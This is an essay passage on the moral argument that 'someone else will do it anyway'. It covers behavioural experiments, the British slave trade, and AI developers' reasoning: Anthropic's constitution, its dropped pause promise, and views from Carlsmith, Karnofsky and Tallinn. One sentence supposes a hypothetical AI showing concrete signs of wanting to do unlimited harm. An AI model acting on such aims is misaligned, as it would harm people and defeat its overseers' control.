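Falk and colleagues tested something close to this game in Bonn with 252 people, mostly students. Everyone first read how a laboratory gasses mice and watched a video of it. In one condition, each person decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years in a comfortable cage. In the other condition, people decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person chose it, all eight of the group's mice were killed.

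Alone, 46.0% of people took the money. In groups, 58.6% did, and every mouse in all 16 groups died.

Suppose a member of a group of eight expects each of the others to take the money with probability 0.3. Her choice matters only if all seven refuse, which has a probability of 0.7⁷, or about 8%. Taking the money therefore carries an 8% chance of killing eight mice that would have lived, an expected loss of about two-thirds of a mouse. A person who takes the money when deciding alone kills one mouse for certain. Being in the group gives her an excuse, but on these numbers it reduces the expected harm by only about a third.

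| Chance that each other person takes the money | Chance of being pivotal | Expected mice lost by taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 21% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 8% | 0.66 |
| 46% | 1.3% | 0.11 |
| 58.6% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

If she thinks each of the others has less than about a 26% chance of acting selfishly, taking the money does more expected harm in the group than it would if she were deciding alone. Above that, the expected harm falls quickly. Some people would take the money even if they were deciding alone, which makes everyone else's choice less likely to decide the outcome. People who are slightly more scrupulous therefore take it too, and this further lowers the chance that any remaining person's choice will be decisive.

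The participants had not completed this process. About half put their chance of being pivotal above 10%, which implies an expected loss of more than 0.8 mice, although the true chance was close to zero. Those who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were much more likely to take the money. Even so, 17.9% of those who were certain they made no difference refused it.

Falk and colleagues estimated from these beliefs and choices that only 8.9% of people would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. If that is right, and everyone had chosen as if deciding alone, about 47% of the groups would have spared their mice. But 8.9% looks low, because 46% of people killed one mouse for the same money. If 46% would also have killed eight, fewer than 1% of the groups would have spared their mice. So the experiment shows that the excuse made people more selfish, but it doesn't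 show how many mice would have lived without it.

The laboratory had bred these mice for research that couldn't use them, and would have gassed them all without the study. The participants learned this only afterwards. Nobody killed a mouse that would have lived without the study, but each person in the first condition still decided whether a mouse lived, and everyone who refused the money saved one. It therefore matters whether we ask what would have happened without the study or what would have happened if the participant had chosen differently.

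A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups, one member choosing to keep €10 was enough to cancel the whole group's €120 donation. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and none of the 15 groups made its donation. Participants then had to choose again, which they hadn't expected. Those deciding alone behaved almost exactly as before, but selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members had just learned that somebody had cancelled the donation.

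People might exaggerate the selfishness of others to make themselves feel better. To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved observers to guess how the groups had behaved. The observers' guesses were about the same as the participants', and both were far too optimistic. The participants had shown some restraint because they misjudged the others, and they lost part of that restraint with experience.

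### Norms, markets and shirts

A shared belief that an act is wrong could interrupt this process, because people would then expect others to refuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people use the replacement excuse to justify selfish choices. They concluded that their data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's effect. The 2017 working paper of the same title made the stronger claim that being replaceable made participants more inclined to act selfishly only where no social norm classed the selfish act as immoral.

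In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) found almost the opposite. In their experiment, five buyers and five sellers traded with each other for money, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only once per round, so a refusal meant fewer trades. In another, there were three times as many trades to make and each person could make three, so a refusal still reduced the total. In a third, any trader could serve the entire market, and a refusal changed nothing.

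| Market | Share trying to make trades with tiny gains and large harm |
|---|---|
| One trade each | 16% |
| Three trades each | 32% |
| Anyone can serve the whole market | 83% |

Trading in the third market was statistically indistinguishable from what it would be if people didn't care about the vaccines at all. Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so there was a norm against it, but most people broke it.

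Because nothing limits how much one person can trade in the third market, Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few ruthless traders had caused most of the damage. They formed groups only from people with middling moral views and told them so, and these groups traded just as much. In another version, people traded more when the experimenters led them to believe that more of the others were trading, which is the self-fulfilling step in the argument.

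These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bartling and Özdemir. Perhaps a norm has to be clear as well as widely held, and traders who disapprove on average may still be unsure whether the norm applies to the next small trade. Bargaining against the clock may also leave them little time to think about norms. These experiments don't directly support either explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether markets make people more selfish when they can't use the replacement excuse. An experiment by Falk and Szech found that 45.9% of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9% would in a market. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a later study by Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found that the difference disappears if people deciding alone also choose repeatedly. Ziegler and colleagues had people make both kinds of decision repeatedly and still found a partial effect.

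The newest work, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), reports an experiment on ordinary shoppers that Holzmann ran with Alexander Danzer on 2,408 people in Germany. Participants chose between a cheap shirt and an organic one, between apples from New Zealand and apples from Germany, and between a flight and a train. The cheaper choice could earn them the price difference, and the cleaner one could trigger a donation to projects that cut emissions. One group first read that the cheap product already existed, or that the flight would go anyway, and that someone else might take it if they didn't.

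That group chose the cheap shirt 7.2 percentage points more often than people who read nothing, and the flight 6.7 points more often, but the excuse had no clear effect on the choice of apples. Another group read only neutral facts, such as that other customers could also buy the product, and the replacement excuse did not work significantly better than those facts. A different excuse, that the product might go to waste, raised all three selfish choices by 8 to 12 points and worked better than the facts alone.

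In a second experiment, Holzmann made the replacement real. Participants could buy up to two products, each of which paid the buyer and caused emissions. A lone buyer bought 0.92 products on average. When a second person could buy whatever the first had left, the average total rose to 1.58. The first buyers didn't buy more on average than lone buyers. They more often took one product and left the other, perhaps out of fairness to the next person, who often bought it. So second buyers did make purchases that first buyers had forgone, but first buyers didn't use this as a reason to buy more.

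The excuse therefore seems strongest where people can see that their own refusal would achieve nothing, as in the groups of eight and the third market. It is weaker when people only read it before buying a shirt. All these experiments involve small sums and strangers, so they are weak evidence of how a board of directors would behave.

### Britain and the slave trade

In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than the ships of any other country. When William Wilberforce and his allies in Parliament proposed to abolish the trade, opponents replied that France and other rivals would take it over, so Britain would lose the profits and the Africans would be no better off.

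The prime minister, William Pitt, answered them in the House of Commons on 2 April 1792. He asked how the evil could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree. Other countries, he said, could use the argument against Britain with more justice: "Why should we abolish the Slave Trade, when Great Britain has not abolished?" The two countries were in the same position as the two reluctant firms, because Britain pointed to France as the replacement and France could do the same with Britain.

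His reply assumes that some of the other countries were reluctant too. One of them, Denmark, had announced a few weeks earlier that it would end its own trade from 1803 without waiting for the others, but its trade was small. The Commons voted that night for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords let the matter drop. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

After Britain withdrew from the slave trade, other carriers did expand, though France was not the main one at first because the war with Britain had driven most of its merchant ships from the sea. According to estimates in SlaveVoyages, a database that historians have compiled from shipping records, Portuguese and Brazilian ships took about 670,000 people from Africa between 1776 and 1800, almost 1.2 million between 1801 and 1825, and 1.3 million between 1826 and 1850. Spanish ships, which had carried very few people before, took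 about 400,000 between 1826 and 1850. French traders returned after the war and continued illegally until about 1831. In all, ships carried around three million people across the Atlantic after Britain withdrew.

We can't calculate R from these numbers. Planters in Brazil and Cuba were buying more people to grow coffee and sugar, so some of the Portuguese and Spanish expansion would have happened even if Britain had kept trading. When Britain stopped carrying captives, it also closed its own colonies to new ones, so no foreign captain could legally replace a British one on the route to Jamaica. This left rivals with less demand to meet, as would a Norwegian cut in both oil production and oil use.

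The opponents of abolition were right that others would carry on the slave trade, and Pitt was too hopeful if he expected Britain's example to be enough to stop them. Britain spent decades using treaties, payments and force. It paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty that banned the trade, but much of the trade to Cuba continued. It kept a naval squadron off West Africa that freed roughly 150,000 people. The trade to Brazil collapsed only after 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours and Brazil passed a law that it enforced. Britain's own withdrawal saved fewer people at first than its supporters hoped, but it made most of these later efforts possible, because Britain could hardly have asked for any of the treaties while its merchants were the largest carriers.

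### Changing what people expect

A law can remove the fear of being undercut. In the painkiller example, a fine of $3 million for selling the drug would make staying out the better choice for both companies, even the less scrupulous one, whatever they expected of each other. The fine can be less than the $5 million that a lone seller would make because the companies' dislike of the harm also deters them. But it must apply to both. If it applies only to the reluctant company, that company stays out, the rival sells, and the public suffers just as much.

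The results from Ziegler and colleagues strengthen the case for such laws, because the traders themselves thought their trading was inappropriate. Someone who wishes nobody sold the drug, but sells it for fear of losing out to competitors, should welcome a ban. But in Holzmann's second experiment, where participants also voted on whether to put a price on the emissions, sharing the market with another buyer lowered support by about five percentage points if the revenue went to the state. It had no significant effect if the revenue went back to the participants or to environmental projects. So the people who most need a common rule may not vote for it, though this seems to depend largely on how the revenue is used.

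Between countries, a treaty has to take the place of a law, and each country may fear being the only one to keep it. Negotiators can reduce that fear by having the treaty take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A country that ratified early therefore knew it wouldn't be bound alone.

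Firms can make conditional commitments as well, and these can restrain a rival that an unconditional refusal would not. Suppose the reluctant drug company promises never to sell the painkiller. The less scrupulous rival, which counts the harm as 4, can then sell alone and come out 1 ahead. If the reluctant company instead promises to stay out only as long as the rival does, the rival has to expect to share the market if it enters. That would leave it at −2, so it does better by staying out. Some proposals to pace AI development rely on promises of this kind.

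Such a promise works only if the rival believes it, each company can see whether the other has started selling, and the reply comes quickly. The rival would still gain by selling if it could have the market to itself for more than two-thirds of the time that the drug is on sale. The promise also won't deter a rival that counts the harm as less than 2, because that rival would rather share the market than have nobody sell. Making the promise is morally difficult too, since the company is threatening to do something it thinks is wrong. A firm might be willing to make that threat over a painkiller but not over a nerve agent.

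Visible refusals can change expectations without any agreement. In another version of the charity experiment, Falk and colleagues had the eight members of each group choose one after another, knowing what the earlier ones had done. As long as nobody had cancelled the donation, people had reason to think their own choice might matter. In the second round, when everyone earlier had refused the money, each later place in the order made a selfish choice about 12 percentage points less likely. But once one person had taken the money, about 95% of those who chose after them did too. Only two of the 30 groups made their donation in either round.

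People who chose first had the best chance to set an example, and in the first round 57% of them refused the money. They put their chance of being pivotal at 31% on average, but the donation went through for only two of the 17 who refused. By the second round just 23% of first movers refused, perhaps because people whose example nobody had followed did not try again.

Consumers also have to be able to tell which company refused. Dewatripont and Tirole concluded that competitive pressure doesn't affect how morally firms behave. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) argues that this holds only if consumers know exactly what each firm does. If they have just a general impression of the industry, a careful firm pays the whole cost of its care but shares the extra sales with its competitors, so the more competitors it has, the less reason it has to be careful.

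Telling people the truth about each other works as a remedy only if the truth is better than they fear. It was worse in Bonn but better in the trading experiment. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), a working paper by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports that people who had been through the markets where each could make several trades had too low an opinion of the others' morals afterwards. They had seen how much everyone traded and didn't allow enough for the others also reasoning about replacement. Holzmann's shoppers likewise overestimated how many people would choose the selfish products, by 11 to 23 percentage points, but correcting this error in a follow-up did not change what they bought.

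### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

When no law or promise is available, a person can still ask what would happen if everyone in the same position made the same choice. Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on a principle we could will everybody to follow. On this view, each drug company should compare a world in which both companies sell with one in which neither does, and decide not to sell.

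Glover thought that the chemist's rule, which is to accept the job if an equally good candidate would otherwise take it, passes this test. But he assumed that the other candidates are willing. If they all follow the same rule, each is willing only because the others are. The rule is consistent with everybody accepting and with everybody refusing, so it doesn't settle which they should do, whereas a rule of simply refusing the job does.

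Another version doesn't appeal to morality. In 1983 the American writer Douglas Hofstadter argued that two equally rational people facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if both choose it. Suppose a drug company thinks its rival is equally likely to sell or stay out, regardless of its own choice. Staying out then costs 3 on average and selling costs 2.5, so it sells. If it instead believes that the rival reasons much as it does and will make the same choice 80% of the time, staying out costs 1.2 on average and selling costs 3.4, so it stays out.

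The usual objection is that one company's choice doesn't cause the other's. The rival may already have decided, and on this view the company should respond to whatever it has decided. Defenders answer that two copies of the same computer program must give the same output, and it would be odd for one of them to plan on being the exception. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to make a choice because it is evidence that others will choose the same way. Even those who accept this reasoning need to be confident that the others reason as they do. Hofstadter expected 20 of his friends to cooperate in a similar game, but 14 did not.

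The argument is weakest against rivals who will act regardless. A company can choose as if for every firm that shares its scruples and its reasoning, but not for one that doesn't. If a single outsider could supply all the painkillers, the like-minded firms would achieve nothing for the public by staying out together. The effect is more gradual in the table for the mice, if we read its first column as the chance that each other person will take the money no matter what. When that chance is 10%, a joint refusal by the rest saves 3.8 mice on average, but at 46% it saves about a tenth of a mouse.

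If rivals can't replace all of the lost output, firms determined to keep selling reduce the benefit of withdrawing but don't eliminate it. In the earlier market example, R was 0.6 when one small firm withdrew, but only about 0.43 when half the market did. A firm that reasons as if it were choosing for that entire half should use the lower figure, but it can't count a competitor that has already said it will keep selling.

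## How do AI developers and their staff use the argument?

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought many of the 50 or so best people would join. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would get start-up-style pay if it worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and the two men founded OpenAI with several others that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

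Altman was using the lesser-harm version of the argument, since he thought AI would come whatever he did and wanted somebody better than Google to build it. Boris Johnson was defending sales that Britain already made, while Altman wanted to start something new. Google was already working on AI, so Altman hoped to change who built it first, rather than fill a place that someone else would otherwise take. He didn't discuss whether a second big project would make AI arrive sooner, or explain why Google would be worse.

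His colleagues gave a reason in September 2017, when Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder. He said OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid a dictatorship based on AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Like Musk, they feared that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind could create such a dictatorship. But they also feared that the terms Musk wanted could give him absolute control of AGI. So OpenAI would be the lesser harm only if it limited the power of its own leaders. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

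### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic admits there that its position is peculiar, because it is building what it thinks may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers building the most capable models than leave that to others who care less about safety.

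This is the lesser-harm version again, which requires the relative harm, k, to be above 1. Anthropic also claims that selling Claude pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence on policy and industry norms.

Anthropic is betting that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining, but it doesn't use the argument to escape responsibility. It writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." It also apologises to Claude for any harm it may be causing unnecessarily, in case Claude's interests matter morally. This fits Kutz's view that people must answer for what they take part in, even if they had good reason to do it.

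Anthropic had earlier relied on a different argument. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that safety research needs the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need such models to prove it. Researchers also have to be able to alter the models and study their inner workings, so paying to use another company's model isn't enough.

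Anthropic's argument for building AI models in order to study their dangers is the influence version of "someone else will do it anyway." It still depends on other developers building such models, because otherwise Anthropic would be creating the danger it wanted to study.

Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but initially kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude once the capability gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. This is close to the no-difference version of the argument, applied to the timing of one product, because a smaller gap means a release adds less to what people can already get elsewhere.

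### Dropping the promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise didn't depend on what other developers did. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise.

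Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without doing so, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

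The argument has to justify more here than it did in the constitution. Anthropic can defend being at the frontier by saying that it is more careful than its rivals. But the old policy required a pause only when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic can defend continuing at that point only by claiming that its rivals would still do more harm than it would.

In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. The company had struggled to tell when a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one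 company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

These reasons explain why Anthropic expected its old policy to force a pause and why it doubted that its warnings would persuade others to act, but not why it should carry on rather than pause. A company without rivals could wait until it was able to secure its models. So the case for dropping the promise still depends on what other developers would do during a pause.

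Anthropic replaced it with a conditional promise. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever anyone else does from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to aim for the stricter set when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its position resembles that of the drug company that stays out of the market only as long as its rival does. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, according to its published list of versions.

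Politicians apply the same reasoning to countries. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the US vice-president, JD Vance, whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. This is a tentative use of the lesser-harm version, and it weighs Chinese control of AI against a different harm, the loss of human control that Douthat had asked about.

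### The normal excuse

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in spring 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

Hinton's remark is a pure example of the no-difference version. He didn't claim to have been more careful than whoever would have done the work instead, or to have restrained the industry from within. He called the argument an excuse, which suggests that he didn't find it entirely convincing.

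The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character, and later wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution. In an essay about the move, he estimated at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He took the job even though he thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

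He was especially worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that its medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk of any company developing it with what we know now. He concluded that the only viable justifications for trying to develop it are those that appeal to the possibility that someone else will do so anyway.

Johnson also had economic reasons for selling arms, but in Carlsmith's view, developers of superintelligence have no justification except that others will build it anyway. On this view, Anthropic would have no good reason to build it if nobody else were going to. Carlsmith also warned that it is easy to use this justification badly, as when a person says that others will build it anyway and that he wants to be part of the action. Wanting to be part of the action doesn't show that anyone is better off because he does the work.

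Carlsmith began his own case for Anthropic by comparing the AI industry as it is with the same industry without Anthropic, which he thought would be worse. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in its own models and publish the results. It can set an example of good safety practice, and officials may take it more seriously when it asks for regulation. Carlsmith thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be.

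He acknowledged that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, and he thought Anthropic might already be taking too much of the talent in AI safety. He was also wary of expecting the company to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

His reasons for taking the job were a form of the influence version of the argument. He didn't claim that a worse candidate would have got it. If anything, he thought he would be hard to replace, because his background suited the work unusually well. He also wanted to see from the inside how companies develop frontier AI. He thought some people could be right to work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good overall, provided their own work did enough good.

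Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic, at least for now. He acknowledged that they gave him a conflict of interest, since a decision to favour safety, such as leaving the race, could cost shareholders a lot of money.

### Would rivals stop too?

Carlsmith considered the objection that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. On this view, Anthropic should do what it wants every company to do, which is to stop. He replied that some developers say they will press ahead regardless of what others do, so Anthropic's choice isn't correlated with theirs. Anthropic therefore can't treat its decision as a decision for all of them, which Hofstadter's reasoning would require. One could instead ask what those developers would do if they had better views, but he found that less natural.

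He supports a global restriction on superintelligence until researchers know much more about making it safe, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other developer does. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, is more emphatic about rivals. In July 2025 he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he rejects the idea that AI companies all wish they could slow down. He accepts that people should sometimes ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like them made the same choice, as with littering. But he thinks too many AI developers either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic left the race, he expects these developers would be delighted and find it easier to recruit.

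Karnofsky makes a lesser-harm version of the argument, although people could easily mistake it for the no-difference version. He thinks that if everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous refused to be involved with AI companies, progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on it. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but he thinks the overall result would be bad. In the terms used for sellers, he believes that R is a little below 1 and that k is high enough to make R × k greater than 1.

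According to Karnofsky, a frontier company that cares about safety can reduce risk in several ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. It can also attract staff who want a responsible employer, which puts pressure on other companies to improve. And because it has powerful models, it can find out what they can do and publish the results.

Karnofsky compared this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and many soon agreed. He thinks this worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the hens. He accepts that the same approach would make AI safer but not safe, and told Wiblin he saw no way to reach low risk without government policy.

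Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky has also said he wouldn't want to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he wasn't sure what the AI wanted, his decision whether to pause would depend on what a pause could achieve. Announcing one might persuade governments or other companies to act, or they might laugh at it and continue, so he would still be using the argument.

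Karnofsky has a large financial stake in the answer. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and Wiblin notes that nobody would see him as independent wherever he worked.

### An investor's version

Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who has long worried that AI could destroy humanity, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Critics often ask why he invests in something he considers so dangerous, and he answers that, contrary to what they usually assume, AI would be developed without his money, and not much later. He says that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds and that Anthropic could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms.

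Tallinn's argument about the money itself is the no-difference version, with R equal to 1. He invests for what he can do with the profits, as MacAskill's Sophie takes her petrochemical job for what she can do with her pay. Tallinn adds that his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is presumably also when his AI shares would be worth most. He allows that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit its early staff, though he isn't sure.

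Tallinn thinks the criticism is fair under theories that tell people to choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons like them. He has noticed that other wealthy people with similar worries, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have followed much the same policy. He also hesitated to invest because doing so would signal approval of the company. But when he imagines a world in which he had declined, he doesn't find it obviously better.

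Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, to become personally involved in something that he thought increased the risk to humanity, or to become biased in the company's favour. These reasons apply even if Anthropic raised just as much money without him. He suspects that people reason too differently for one person's choice to count as a choice for many others, so he didn't base his refusal on the idea that he was choosing for everyone like him.

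### Staff who left

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He wrote that the industry was stuck in a bad equilibrium because even if one company wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. He asked companies to be candid about the safety rules needed to escape this situation. Anthropic described a similar problem a year later when it dropped its promise to pause.

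Several people resigned from AI companies in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, left on 9 February with a public letter saying that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where he felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't discuss who would replace him.

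The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that she had once believed she could help the people building AI anticipate the problems it would cause, but had come to think that OpenAI no longer asked the questions she had joined to help answer. Hitzig had relied on the influence version of the argument, and she could stop believing it without changing her mind about whether other companies would build the same technology.

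Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, left in March over the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense. She thought the company should have deliberated more about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorisation. She described her decision as a matter of principle. Like Williams's George, she objected to what she would be part of, so her objection would hold even if someone else were willing to take her place.

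Some people who stay have tried to decide in advance what would make them leave. One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 listed conditions for quitting, some of them before starting the job. One condition is a severe or wilful violation of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Another is that the trust that can appoint members of Anthropic's board is abolished without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

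## Would others build frontier AI as soon, and less carefully?

People who defend working at Anthropic mostly rely on the forecast that its rivals would build frontier AI about as soon without it, and less carefully. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on both speed and care, though the best figures on speed don't quite measure how soon rivals would build frontier AI without Anthropic.

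### How close are the rivals?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for what a language model can do. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models held first place between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

A new leading model often comes from the company that was already ahead. Going by Epoch AI's scores and release dates, OpenAI's models led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. But OpenAI's rivals were close behind. Anthropic took eight weeks to release a model that scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025, and 12 weeks to beat GPT-5.4 Pro the following spring. The models' scores differed by only about a point, well within the margin of error, so the true delays could be longer or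 shorter.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average rises to six months if catching up means scoring higher than the frontier model, rather than statistically close to it. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

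These figures suggest that if Anthropic closed tomorrow, another company would soon match its best model. They don't show how fast AI would have advanced if Anthropic had never existed, because rivals can copy an invention once it is on sale. Engineers change jobs and take ideas with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Companies also spend more when a rival pulls ahead. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but made such models an emergency priority only after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

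Suppose one company reaches some capability in January and a rival reaches it in March. The rival copied the leader's approach and hired two of its engineers. Without that help, it would have needed until December. The rival was only two months behind, but if the leader had never existed, the capability would have arrived 11 months later than it did.

The gap can also overstate how long other companies would have taken without Anthropic. Many of its researchers would probably have worked for those companies, which could also have bought the chips it bought and raised money from its investors. They might then have moved faster than they did.

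The number of rivals matters too. In 2026 a developer that can't learn from Anthropic can learn from OpenAI or Google, so losing any one company should delay the others by weeks or months at most. Far fewer companies were building large language models in 2020, so the recent figures are much better evidence about a company deciding whether to leave now than about one that decided to enter years ago.

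### The model Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had trained the first Claude by the spring of 2022 but decided not to release it then, which provides a rough test of what restraint can achieve. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

OpenAI did release ChatGPT before Anthropic released Claude, as the replaceability argument predicts, but only after about half a year. If a public Claude would have set off the same rush of investment as ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed that rush by several months. Claude might not have had that effect, since ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI. Waiting also put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because OpenAI won the customers and the fame.

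Anthropic's caution about releasing models didn't last. Some early investors came away from talks with its leaders believing that it would not push the frontier, and would release only models that competitors had already matched. Employees have since described this as a general aim, not a commitment. In early 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could no longer claim that it was only keeping up. The short leads began with that release, but Claude 3 didn't necessarily cause them, because several companies had by then spent a year trying to catch GPT-4.

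### Did safety-minded researchers speed up the field?

Critics say the problem began before Anthropic existed. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In January 2020 some of them published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves predictably as its size, training data and computing power increase. In the critics' view, this work showed every competitor what to build. They point out that no other company was then training such models on so much text, and that Google hesitated even after seeing GPT-3. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that these researchers removed most of the obstacles. The founders then left OpenAI and started Anthropic, which gave OpenAI a competitor.

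This estimate is hard to check. Google published the transformer in 2017, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported similar scaling patterns the same year, so others already had some of the main ideas. Someone still had to pay to test them on a huge model, and the critics may be right that OpenAI did so years before anyone else would have.

Defenders of safety-minded developers reply, as Karnofsky does, that who builds AI matters more than when it is built. This argument is persuasive if AI would arrive a few months later without those developers, but much less so if it would arrive several years later.

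Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models far more informative, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

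If Amodei is right, speeding up the field in 2020 may have done little damage to safety research. It brought forward both the first informative models and the dangerous ones, perhaps leaving researchers as much time between the two. Governments did lose time, though, since they don't need a powerful model to start writing laws. The argument also doesn't justify a company speeding up the field now, because that would use up the time he considers most valuable.

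Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges part of this problem. He believes Anthropic makes the industry safer by starting a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. He writes that this works better if Anthropic leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy overall, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

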